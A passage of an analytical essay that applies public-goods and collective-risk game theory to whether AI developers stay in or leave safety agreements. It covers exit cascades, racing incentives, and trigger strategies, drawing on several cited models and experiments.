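| 0 | 0.05 | 15 + 80p | No value is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 15 + 30p | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 15 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 1 (never leaves) | 15 − 15p | 0.16 |
| 1 | Never leaves | 15 − 20p | 0.15 |

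When k is below 0.8, or more generally 1 − c/b, a contributor in a doomed pool has more reason to leave as the risk rises. Above that threshold, it has less reason to leave as the risk rises, because the 20 it saves is more likely to be lost in the disaster. At k = 1 and p above 0.75, leaving is a net loss, so the contributor stays only because it has little chance of keeping what it would save. A pivotal contributor has a better reason to stay because it can prevent the disaster, and at k = 1 a risk of 15% is enough to make preventing it worth the 20.

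Most contributors don't know which position they are in. Suppose a contributor at k = 1 believes that it is pivotal with probability π, and that otherwise the pool will fail whether it stays or leaves. It prefers staying when p is at least 15/(20 + 80π). This threshold is 0.75 at π = 0, 0.25 at π = 0.5 and 0.15 at π = 1. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026) models a similar dependence, in which players can pay extra for a shared protection that starts working only once enough of them take part.

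Under full coupling, a developer that leaves faces the same p as a free rider inside the pool and ends up exactly m worse off. A pivotal contributor that would not leave at a p of 0.15 might still stop contributing while staying in the pool, because free-riding remains attractive until p reaches c/b, or 0.20. So with these numbers, a right to leave gives members no new temptation as long as m is positive. If a developer that drops the rules earns more from developing faster than it loses in other ways, m is negative, and leaving is better for it than free-riding at every level of risk.

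The easier it is to escape, the higher the risk must be for the pivotal contributor to stay. At k = 0.5 it would stay only if the risk were at least 30%, and at k = 0.15 or below it would leave even if disaster were certain for those left behind. Without the many other groups in the migration simulation, a contributor's escape only removes its contribution.

### What people do when they can buy their own way out

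Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, ran an experiment close to the k = 0 row. Groups of four started with 100 points each and had ten rounds to put 160 points into a common fund. If they succeeded, everyone kept what they had not spent. If they failed, unprotected members were certain to lose it, so p was 1. Each member could also buy private protection, which saved their remaining points whatever happened to the group and so brought k down to 0. A member who bought protection could still pay into the common fund, so buying it isn't quite the same as leaving, but few people would want to pay for both.

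A fair share of the common fund was 40 points. When private protection cost 80 points, 80% of members solved the problem together, but when it cost 40, 99% protected themselves. That was sensible, because private protection then cost no more than a fair share and didn't depend on anyone else. At a price of 60, a member could keep 60 points by paying a fair share in a group that succeeded, or 40 by buying private protection. Yet groups tended to choose private protection until it cost about 68 points, or 1.7 times a fair share. Across all prices, groups could have saved an average of 45 points each by coordinating on the common fund.

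The formula for a pivotal contributor predicts that nobody should pay 60 to avoid paying 40, but participants left more readily than it predicts. The formula assumes that the others will do their part, and these participants had no such guarantee. Gross and De Dreu could not separate fear of exploitation from fear that the group would narrowly fail, or from a preference for self-reliance. When members could fine one another, more groups reached the collective solution, but free-riding did not change, and members who relied on the group and members who relied on themselves spent so much on fining each other that overall earnings fell.

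If developers behave in the same way, anything that looks like private protection could lead them to leave a regime, even if it costs much more than complying. For example, a company might leave because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that its own security would protect it from whatever its rivals released.

At k = 1, the problem is that outsiders share in the group's success as well as its failure. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, study this for a public good that people can enjoy without paying, under rules that charge each participant according to how much they value it. Economists had designed many such rules assuming that everyone takes part. In one of their examples, if two people both join, they fund 5 units, and the first person's well-being is 4.22. If that person stays out, the other funds 3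 units alone, and the first person's well-being rises to 5.20, because 3 free units are worth more to them than 5 they have to help pay for. The second person would gain from staying out too.

Saijo and Yamato prove that no rules of this type give everyone a reason to join in all circumstances. As the number of people grows, the circumstances in which everyone wants to join become rarer and eventually vanish. People's choices also depend on what they expect others to do. They stay out if they think the rest will carry on without them, but have a reason to join if they think enough others would stay out as well.

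In Saijo and Yamato's setting, the public good comes in any quantity, so one absentee makes it smaller but doesn't destroy it. A collective-risk dilemma with a sharp target is more favourable to an agreement, because a pivotal member who leaves brings back the whole risk for everyone, including themselves. But if AI risk rises smoothly as safety efforts fall short, the situation is closer to Saijo and Yamato's, and full coupling alone will not keep developers in, because each would lose a little safety by leaving and save the whole cost of complying.

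### How much of the risk an AI developer can leave behind

For a global catastrophe, k is close to 1 wherever the developer is based. If someone used a rival's model to design a pandemic, it would reach the staff, customers and investors of the developer that left. So would the effects of losing control of a very capable system. Moving offices, computers or legal seat would change only the developer's regulators.

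A developer also faces practical limits on how much it can move. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, which shows that a developer can change its legal seat and move key staff. But Manus relied on models that other companies had trained and had no large data centres to leave behind. A frontier developer needs enormous amounts of computing power, and the buildings and electricity supplies for it take years to arrange. It can rent capacity abroad, but since 2022 US export controls have limited which countries can buy the most advanced AI chips.

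A developer that moved its headquarters would also still have to follow the rules of the places where it sells. The EU's AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established, so a developer can avoid it only by giving up customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned law, but took this back within days. In July 2024, Meta said that it would withhold a forthcoming model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty there. These episodes suggest that companies can escape a regulator without relocating if they give up some business, and that they lose less by withholding one product than by leaving a market altogether.

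Voluntary commitments are even easier to leave, because the developer doesn't have to move its offices or give up a market. Here m is mainly the trust the developer loses among customers, staff and governments, minus what it gains from developing faster.

Leaving offers more protection from other consequences of a failed regime. If members release a model that leaks customers' data or gives dangerous medical advice, the victims will sue the company responsible. A developer that left earlier may avoid the claims and some of the embarrassment, though a serious accident at one company can still bring new laws and public hostility for the whole industry. Leaving can also worsen a developer's own legal position, because after an accident a court may ask why it stopped following safety rules that its competitors considered necessary.

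A developer's overall k therefore depends on which harms it counts. Suppose that a regime's failure would ruin a company through a global catastrophe in three-quarters of cases, and through lawsuits and lost trust in the rest. If leaving removes none of the former risk and four-fifths of the latter, then

k = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8.

With b = 100 and m = 5, a free rider leaves when p exceeds 0.25. If the company's managers ignore catastrophe, perhaps because it seems remote or because no competitor plans for it, they count only the local harms. In that case k is 0.2, and they leave once they put the chance of those harms above about 6%. They would leave to escape lawsuits but would still be exposed to the larger danger. Governments and insurers could therefore make a regime more stable by giving companies a reason to take catastrophic risk into account, even without restricting the right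 to leave.

### When attempts to leave usually fail

Work on repeated games seems to give more reason for hope. If a developer can't really escape the risk, its attempts to leave will in a sense fail, but in one model the option to leave supports cooperation even when nine in ten attempts fail.

The model comes from *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022). In the main version, three players meet for an unlimited number of rounds. In each round, they contribute, free-ride or opt out for a fixed safe income, and players who opt out can return later. Their choices depend on what everyone did in the previous round. Over time, players copy strategies that earn more. At r = 1.4 and a safe income of 0.1, cooperation reached about 94%. It was low when everyone had to take part in every round. It was also low in a single-round version with the option to stay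 out, where it never exceeded 40% at any r or safe income tested.

Small groups cannot explain this result, because r is below 2, which makes free-riding tempting even in a group of two. The option to leave works here as part of a punishment. In the most common successful strategy, players contribute as long as everyone does. If one player free-rides, they all free-ride in the next round, opt out for the round after that, and then start contributing again.

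The extra round of opting out makes cheating unprofitable. When all three players contribute, each earns 0.40 per round. A player who free-rides on the other two earns 0.93, a gain of 0.53. If the others responded by free-riding for one round and then forgave, the offender would lose only 0.40 and still come out ahead. In a further round of opting out, the offender earns 0.10 instead of 0.40, which raises the total loss to 0.70, more than the gain. A higher safe income would make this punishment milder, and Chen, Zhou and Wang found that too large an income reduces cooperation. In a separate experiment with a game played only once, *The Effect of Voluntary Participation on Cooperation* (2017) likewise found that being free not to take part raised contributions only because people could use it as a threat against free riders.

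Chen, Zhou and Wang then allowed attempts to opt out to fail, in which case the player repeats its previous action. Cooperation declined gradually until the failure rate reached 90%, and dropped below half only when more than 99% of attempts failed.

Opting out has two functions in this model, and failed attempts do little harm to either. If a player tries to opt out after a round of free-riding and fails, that player free-rides again, so the punishment continues. Opting out also signals the players to start again. In some of the successful strategies, everyone returns to contributing as soon as one player gets out, and in others once two have. If each attempt fails 90% of the time, at least one of three players gets out in 27% of rounds, so the first success takes fewer than four rounds on average, a negligible delay in a game without end. At a failure rate of 99%, the average wait is about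 34 rounds. Players in the model also make mistakes in 1% of their decisions, so a group of three makes one about every 34 rounds. Groups then spend roughly as long recovering from a mistake as they do waiting for the next one, which probably explains why cooperation collapses around that failure rate.

A 90% failure rate is very different from a coupling of 0.9. In the repeated game, a player who succeeds in leaving receives the full safe income, and one who fails can try again in the next round. With coupling, a developer can leave on its first attempt and still be exposed, and trying again doesn't reduce the exposure. The three players are all safe if they all opt out, but developers are all in more danger than before if they all abandon a safety regime and keep developing.

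The recovery also takes time, and a shared disaster may come first. Suppose that each round in which all three players free-ride carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that ends the game, and that the group starts contributing again as soon as one player manages to opt out. If 90% of attempts to opt out fail, the catastrophe comes before the first success about 29% of the time. If 99% fail, it does so about 79% of the time.

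## How one departure changes the risk for everyone else

Most of the examples so far hold the failure probability p fixed when a player leaves. This simplifies the algebra but is unrealistic for a small group, where a departure can take away a contribution the others need, rid them of a free rider, or turn a partner into a competitor. How the risk changes depends heavily on whether the target shrinks along with the membership.

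### Targets that shrink and targets that don't

Suppose a regime succeeds if at least 60% of its members contribute. If only two of its five members do, it is one short of the three it needs. If two free riders then leave, the remaining three members need only 1.8 contributors, so the existing two are enough even though nobody has contributed more. The simulation by Chen and colleagues uses a proportional target of this kind, which is one reason departures help so much there.

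If the regime exists to prevent a global catastrophe, and the two free riders keep building systems as dangerous as before, the world still needs three careful developers out of five, whether or not the other two belong to the regime. Because this target is absolute, the two departures don't lower it and make no one safer.

| Starting point | Who leaves | Target of 60% of remaining members | Absolute target of three |
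|---|---|---|---|
| 2 contributors among 5 | Two free riders | Met (2, needs 1.8) | Missed |
| 3 contributors among 5 | One contributor | Missed (2, needs 2.4) | Missed |
| 4 contributors among 5 | One contributor | Met (3, needs 2.4) | Met |
| 4 contributors among 5 | Two contributors | Met (2, needs 1.8) | Missed |

There are cases in between. If leaving made the two free riders somewhat less dangerous to the rest, they would still count towards the target, but for less than a full member each. With these numbers, their departure rescues the group only if at least five-sixths of their danger disappears with them. That seems unlikely for a developer that leaves in order to go faster, and its danger to the others may well grow. (Coupling measures how much of the group's risk reaches a leaver, whereas the danger here runs from the leaver to the group.)

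A proportional target is more plausible when a regime has a narrower purpose. If members mainly want customers to trust a common safety label, they gain when a careless company loses the right to use it. In *Why the Paris climate agreement might be better off without the US*, Kemp (2017) made a similar case about diplomacy, arguing that the Trump administration could do more damage inside the agreement than outside it. One risk Kemp saw in continued membership was that the US would miss its emissions target. But American emissions cause the same warming whether or not the US is a member, so any benefit from its departure had to come from how the other countries then behaved.

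Some evidence suggests that the remaining members can carry on after a departure. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organisations from 1909 onwards and found that withdrawals did not, on average, make an organisation more likely to die. The member that leaves is often one whose preferences have drifted from the others', so the rest may find it easier to agree. After the Brexit referendum, for instance, popular support for integration rose in other EU countries. Withdrawals by economically powerful states were even associated with survival, often because the organisation reformed or the state came back. However, the risk of death did rise when founding members withdrew.

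I would not take much comfort from this for AI.

This study counts an organisation as surviving if it has at least three members, a secretariat and a plenary meeting at least once a decade. A safety regime could meet these criteria while missing its target every year. The average member of a large organisation is also dispensable, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers, and any that sign at the start are founding members.

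### Leavers that help or harm those who stay

Song and colleagues modelled the effect of leavers on a public goods game like that of Hauert and colleagues, in which contributions again grow by a factor r. Players can contribute 1, free-ride, stay out for a fixed exit payoff, or contribute 1 and also punish free riders. Each player who stays out changes the pool by an amount e, which is positive if non-participants help and negative if they do harm, so each participant receives

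(r × contributors + e × non-participants) / participants.

Each contributor loses the 1 they put in. Punishers also contribute 1, and lose another 0.3 for each free rider in the group. Each free rider loses 1 for every punisher.

With an exit payoff of 1, punishing contributors dominate, meaning that they account for at least half of the long-run state, once r reaches about 2 if non-participants have no effect. Helpful non-participants (e = 1) lower this threshold to about 1.4, and harmful ones (e = −1) raise it to about 3. At r = 3, the long-run results are as follows:

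| Exit payoff | Helpful non-participants | No effect | Harmful non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishers 88% | Punishers 86% | Non-participation 85%, punishers 13% |
| 0.5 | Free riders 100% | Punishers 86% | Punishers prevail |

The top right cell looks most like AI, where exit may be both profitable and harmful. The population gets stuck there because the first players to return earn less than they would by staying out. Suppose that in a group of five, two players return to contribute and three stay out. Without the harm from exit, the two would each earn 2. With it, they share 6 − 3 = 3 and each end up with 0.50 after paying in, compared with 1 for staying out. A third contributor would raise their earnings to 1.33 each.

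At an exit payoff of 0.5, the same two players break even. The harm from leavers still slows recovery, because the chance that a single contributor eventually takes over a population of non-participants falls from 0.16 to 0.05. But free riders still do worse than non-participants, so non-participation keeps displacing free-riding, and contributors and punishers can then return. Cooperation can therefore survive harm from leavers if the exit payoff is low enough.

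The outcome can even be worse if those who leave still help the group. At the lower exit payoff, two free riders in a group with three helpful non-participants earn 1.50 each and have no reason to leave, so free-riding takes over completely. A company that left a safety regime but kept publishing its safety research might, to a lesser degree, give members that were doing little a reason to stay and keep free-riding.

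This supports making exit less profitable, within limits. With harmful leavers at r = 3, punishment lasts until the exit payoff falls to about −0.9. But when Song and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of parameters, punishment almost vanished in most combinations with a negative exit payoff. In their model, the option to leave keeps free riders from taking over, and a penalty so high that nobody would leave removes that option.

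Arenas, Camacho and colleagues (2011), in *The Joker effect*, found a case in which the harm itself brings cooperation back. Their "jokers" take no part in the common project, earn nothing and each do damage d, which the rest of the group shares. Free riders in a group full of jokers lose money, so joking replaces free-riding. A lone contributor among jokers in a group of n still comes out ahead if

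r > 1 + d(n − 1).

With n = 5 and d = 0.4, contributors, free riders and jokers cycle indefinitely when r exceeds 2.6, but contributors are common only in short bursts. If r is too low, jokers take over permanently. If jokers do no damage, contributors die out.

### A reason to leave when the risk has not changed

In both models, players leave projects that have gone bad. A developer can also have a reason to leave a regime that is working, because the first company to reach a more capable system may win the market. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this contest together with a shared danger.

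Three labs go through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and sticks to it. A lab that spends a larger share finishes sooner, but has less safety knowledge at each stage. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab is more likely to win if it finishes early. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

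Gan calculates the hurdle for one more month of delay, which is the smallest reduction in hazard that makes the month worthwhile. Hazard here is the sum of each month's danger over the whole period. Under a common rule, all the labs delay together and no lab's odds change. The only loss comes from waiting a month longer for the payoff. Gan sets this loss at 0.25%, so the hurdle is also 0.25%.

A lab that delays alone pays the same 0.25% and also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs it another 2.5% of its expected payoff. In return, only its own third of the industry's hazard falls. Its hurdle is therefore

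3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%,

or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. This leads to very different speeds:

| | Computing power spent on capabilities | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
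| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Suppose the labs merely pledge to keep to the slowest pace. At that pace, another month of delay would reduce the hazard by 0.25%, which is why the common rule goes no slower. A lab that speeds up to finish a month early adds about 0.08%, a third of the 0.25%, to the hazard it faces, but gains 2.75%. Every lab has this incentive from the first day, so the pledge breaks down.

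In Gan's baseline, a further month of delay is worth less the slower the labs are already going, so the temptation to leave is strongest when the risk is lowest. A successful pledge therefore gives its members a reason to break it, unlike in the migration model, where members of a group that meets its target have no reason to move. An exit trigger based on the level of risk would not detect this motive.

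*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a starker version, in which the shared catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the conditions that determine when to move, so players decide based on their fear of coming second. In Gan's model, the risk does not cancel out, because a lab can still reduce its own third of the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that when the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

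### What one lab's restraint or departure achieves

Gan also calculates what happens if one lab slows down and the other two respond as suits them best:

| Restrained lab's share of computing power spent on capabilities | Rivals' share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three kept to the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

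In each case, one lab achieves between 27% and 30% of the reduction that a common rule would bring, a little less than its share of the industry. In the first row, its rivals slow down too, from 50% to 35%. But with a smaller prize, modest restraint by one lab can make its rivals speed up. Anthropic's pause on releasing advanced models, which Eadicicco reported, is a different kind of restraint, because holding back a release does not by itself slow research.

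The same model gives a rough estimate of the effect of a departure. Gan does not report this case, but it can be calculated because the industry's hazard is the average of the three labs' hazards. If one lab left the common rule and returned to 50% while the other two kept to the agreed pace, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 6% to about 39%. A second departure would raise it to about 61%, and a third to 75%. The first departure adds the most risk, and the two remaining labs get much less risk reduction from their restraint than they expected when they agreed to it.

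Departures also fragment the industry, because labs under a common rule act as one, while each lab that leaves competes for itself. In Gan's model, the threshold for accepting a month of delay rises from 5.0% with two racing labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe, though in their model, unlike Gan's, each firm has fewer resources when there are more firms.

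A regime that regulates safety work but not speed still lets labs race. Gan makes this point about the White House Accord, which sets no limit on how fast companies develop. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk from racing would fall from 75% to about 54%, but labs would put everything else they had into capabilities, and they wouldn't need to leave the regime to do so. With a common limit on speed as well, the risk would be about 4%.

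If labs published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so they would have no incentive to race. Gan finds that labs would then slow to the coordinated pace on their own. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

The 18 months and the 75% are judgements about a scenario, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capabilities, and sets the strength of the contest to match. The 8.3% is therefore the hurdle that would explain such a race, and nobody has measured it in real companies.

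With a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7%, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed 50%. The case for delay also depends on safety research making progress during the delay. If it made none, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. Each lab also picks one speed for the whole period, so it cannot respond to a rival's departure by speeding up later. This rules out the threats that might hold an agreement together.

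### When one exit leads to another

An exit that raises the risk for everyone else may cause another member to leave. In an invented example, five developers will leave if the risk reaches 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 respectively. The risk starts at 0.10, so the first developer leaves.

If each departure adds 0.05 to the risk, the first raises it to 0.15. The second developer then leaves, which raises it to 0.20, and so on until all five have left and the risk is 0.35. If each departure adds only 0.02, the first raises the risk to 0.12. This is below the second developer's trigger of 0.15, so the remaining four developers stay.

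In general, put the triggers in order from lowest to highest and call them t₁ to tₙ. If the risk starts at p₀ and each exit adds d, everyone leaves only if

p₀ + (j − 1)d ≥ tⱼ for every j from 1 to n.

The cascade stops at the first developer for which this condition fails. If departures add different amounts of risk, the sum of the earlier additions replaces (j − 1)d.

A small change in one developer's trigger can therefore decide the outcome. If the third developer's trigger is 0.21 instead of 0.20, and each exit still adds 0.05, the cascade stops after two departures, with the risk at 0.20. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) introduced this kind of reasoning for choices that depend on how many others have already made them. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) retell its best-known example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. In a crowd of 100, one person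 will act alone, one will act after one other person has, one after two others have, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up acting. If the person who needs one other needs two instead, only the first person acts.

Macy and Evtushenko then let people sometimes act against their thresholds. A little randomness made the results more predictable because it let cascades continue past small gaps between thresholds, and it could also start a cascade when nobody would otherwise have moved first. These effects were stronger in larger groups, so the outcome among five developers would remain hard to predict.

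Commercial motives can have the same effect as that randomness. Suppose the risk starts at 0.09, too low to make anyone leave. The developer least worried about risk, with a trigger of 0.30, leaves anyway to win the market. Each exit adds 0.05, so the risk rises to 0.14, and the other four leave one after another. The race that Gan describes could therefore start a cascade of exits among developers that did not want to race.

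*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) reaches a similar result for institutions that benefit from sharing information. Each exit lowers the benefit to those that remain, which may lead another to leave. A large coalition and a small one can both be stable, and payments tied to what each member contributes can prevent this chain of exits.

All this assumes that a higher risk makes developers more likely to leave, which is doubtful if they can't escape the risk by leaving. With the illustrative numbers of the previous section and full coupling, a pivotal contributor stays when the risk is at least 0.15, so a rising risk gives it more reason to stay. If the absolute target is three contributors and there are four, none of them is pivotal. If one leaves, the other three all become pivotal, and the regime may be more stable than before. If a second leaves, the target is out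 of reach, and the last two gain by leaving unless the risk is above 0.75. So under full coupling, a cascade is most likely to start when developers no longer expect the target to be met.

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits since 1914, about a fifth of them suspensions, and concludes that one country's exit does not usually lead others to leave. Exits cluster in times of geopolitical turmoil, and about half of the countries that withdraw later return. But most of these organisations are not competing with their former members for a prize, and a departure rarely makes the remaining members much less safe.

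### Whether the cautious or the reckless leave first

In the cascade example, the developer with the lowest trigger leaves first. If leaving offers some protection, that is the most cautious developer, because it tolerates the least risk. Similarly, in health insurance, healthy people leave a generous plan because they are paying for others' treatment. Their departure raises the plan's price, which drives out the next healthiest. *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1997) reports that after Harvard began contributing the same amount to every employee health plan, the most generous one disappeared within three years. A careful developer might likewise leave an agreement because it no longer wants its reputation to benefit less careful members.

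If the prize is the motive, the reckless have more reason to go first, because they give less weight to the hazard they add. The order matters because the two types may add very different amounts of risk. Keep the five triggers from before, and let the exits add 0.25 in total, as they did at 0.05 each:

| Risk added by each exit, from lowest trigger to highest | Who leaves | Final risk |
|---|---|---|
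| 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08 | Only the first | 0.12 |
| 0.08, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | All five | 0.35 |

In the first row, the developers quickest to leave are also the safest outside the regime. A cautious company that leaves may keep most of its own safety rules, so its exit does little harm and the cascade stops. In the second row, the most dangerous developers are the quickest to leave, and all the others then leave too.

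A cautious developer may not stay cautious on its own. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause dangerous development. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's promise wasn't part of a shared agreement, but the same reasoning would apply to the last careful members of one. Cautious developers may leave soon after reckless ones, with each exit adding more risk than the cautious developers' past conduct would suggest.

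### How high risk can lock itself in

Once most contributors have gone, a high risk may not bring them back. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) models a collective-risk dilemma in which free-riding raises both the risk, p, and the cost of contributing, c, and contributing lowers them. A higher risk also raises the cost. The number of contributors a group needs stays fixed, and players cannot leave.

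One outcome is stable at every setting. In it, nobody contributes, disaster is certain if the target is missed, and contributing requires the largest possible sacrifice. Players stand to lose everything, but none of them can reach the target alone.

In the model, groups have eight members and need five contributors, b is 2, and the cost c ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. At the highest risk and cost, a player gains from contributing only if they have at least a 15% chance of being pivotal, which requires about 36% of the population to be contributing already. Contributing dies out below that level, but above it the share of contributors can settle at about 77%, where roughly nine groups in ten meet the target and the rest lose everything.

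At the lowest cost, cooperation needs to be at only about 24% to start recovering. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a temporary subsidy could move a population to a better outcome that lasts after the subsidy ends. Requiring more contributors per group raises cooperation where it survives, but makes it harder to establish when it starts low.

The model has an infinite population, so these percentages don't translate into a number of developers. Its assumption about cost is also questionable. Restraint does cost a developer more when its rivals are racing, as in Gan's model, but governments or insurers might respond to a visible danger by making restraint cheaper. If they don't, a regime that has lost most of its members could face a high risk that everyone recognises, but no single developer would have reason to return and reduce it.

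## When the threat of leaving holds an agreement together

Unlike the labs in Gan's contest model, real developers can respond to one another. Each member may keep to the rules solely because it knows the others will return to full speed as soon as it breaks them. Leaving then works as a penalty, even if it doesn't protect the firms that leave from the shared risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing, a disaster ends both firms' profits for good, so the coupling k is 1 and a firm that leaves escapes none of the risk. The threat to leave can still deter violations, because carrying it out makes the offender worse off too.

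### Leaving over a breach and leaving over a rise in risk

Under a breach trigger, members leave when somebody breaks the rules. Under a risk trigger, they leave when the failure probability p passes some level, whatever the cause. Either trigger can deter breaches, but only to the extent that breaking the rules makes members more likely to leave.

Suppose that a member gains 5 by breaking the rules, and that each member loses 40 if the regime collapses. With a breach trigger and imperfect monitoring, the other members leave after 60% of breaches, and leave by mistake 2% of the time when nobody has broken the rules. Breaking the rules raises the chance of collapse by 58 percentage points, so the offender loses an average of 23.2 from the added risk, far more than the 5 it gains.

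With a risk trigger, the regime might collapse 30% of the time even if everyone complies, because safety research stalls or an outsider releases a dangerous model. Suppose cheating by one member raises this to 35%. The added risk of collapse now gives the cheater an expected loss of only 2, which is less than it gains by cheating. Members that comply lose 12 on average through events they did not cause.

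The difference shrinks when a rise in risk is good evidence of a breach. A risk trigger could also make sense as self-protection if leaving took a developer out of danger, but leaving doesn't protect a developer from a global catastrophe.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes both kinds of trigger in its model. Danger begins only once the more advanced firm passes the safety threshold. Firms develop at speeds from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and the threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Each firm sees how capable its rival is.

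A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability A′, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βA′), with α greater than β.

Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's, so a firm earns more by being ahead. Because α is greater than β, both firms also earn more when they advance together.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, the discount rate is 3, and the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold. The firms start level with each other, exactly on the threshold. If both pace at speed 0.5, profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and there is no danger. If both race at speed 1, profits grow at 1, but a disaster arrives at rate λ. Per unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 and racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + λ) = 1/(2 + λ). Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as racing when λ is 0.5 or higher.

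The upper cutoff comes from a different comparison, between pacing and racing for a leader that is at the threshold and faces a rival that will never slow down. If the leader paces, its own progress adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to its profit growth and the rival's progress subtracts 1, so its profit stays constant. If it races, its profit grows at 1 but it faces the hazard λ. Once λ exceeds 1, the leader gains by pacing for a while, even though the rival will never do the same.

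The general cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With these numbers, the three regions look like this:

| Hazard λ | Value of pacing forever | Value of racing forever | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

(If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.)

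The table compares two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, a firm that is ahead chooses its best response to that, and firms that are level on the threshold move with it. Under both strategies, a firm's choices depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, not on what anyone did earlier.

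At a hazard of 0.4, either firm can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 0.417 by racing, whatever the other does. Permanent pacing gives each firm only 0.4, so no promise or threat can sustain it.

At 0.9 both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader paces while the rival races, the rival draws level after 0.2 time units. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing too, and its slowdown is worth 0.340 per unit of its current profit, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing from the start. If the rival instead paces once it has drawn level, the same formulas give 0.370. The leader is therefore better off slowing down only if the rival will pace after catching up, which the leader has to guess.

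### A permanent race as the penalty

Fudenberg and Koh next let firms base their choices on past behaviour. In their third proposition, both firms pace as long as both have always kept to the threshold, and both race forever after any departure, a strategy known as a grim trigger. If the firms start level on the threshold, permanent joint pacing can be an equilibrium exactly when each firm finds it at least as good as joint racing at every capability level that pacing will reach.

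The result also holds for many profit functions besides the one above. It requires that a firm's profit rise with its own capability at a proportional rate of at least α and never rise with its rival's capability. It also requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α, which equals 1 in the example.

Without an agreement, a firm that races does at least as well as it would in a joint race, because its rival cannot go faster than full speed. So if joint racing is worth more than pacing, some firm will abandon pacing. This first part of the proof holds at any level of hazard.

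The threat must also be believable. Once a rival is racing permanently, a firm that falls one unit of capability behind lowers the logarithm of its profit by at least 2. Falling behind reduces cumulative hazard by at most λ/(1 − g) = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Since the loss is larger than the reduction in hazard, a firm that has threatened to race does better by racing and will do so.

Finally, the rival sees a departure at once, so the offender gains no lead. It gives up pacing worth 0.4 for a joint race worth 0.345, a loss of about 14%. The firm that kept to the rules loses just as much, and it carries out the threat only because racing is its best option once the other firm has left.

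At a hazard of 1.2 the possible saving is 2.4, which is more than 2. A firm that was ahead would now rather slow down than race forever, so the threat of a permanent race is no longer credible. Pacing still holds because the strategy includes a milder response. The firm left behind races until it is level again, both firms pause until safety catches up, and then they return to pacing.

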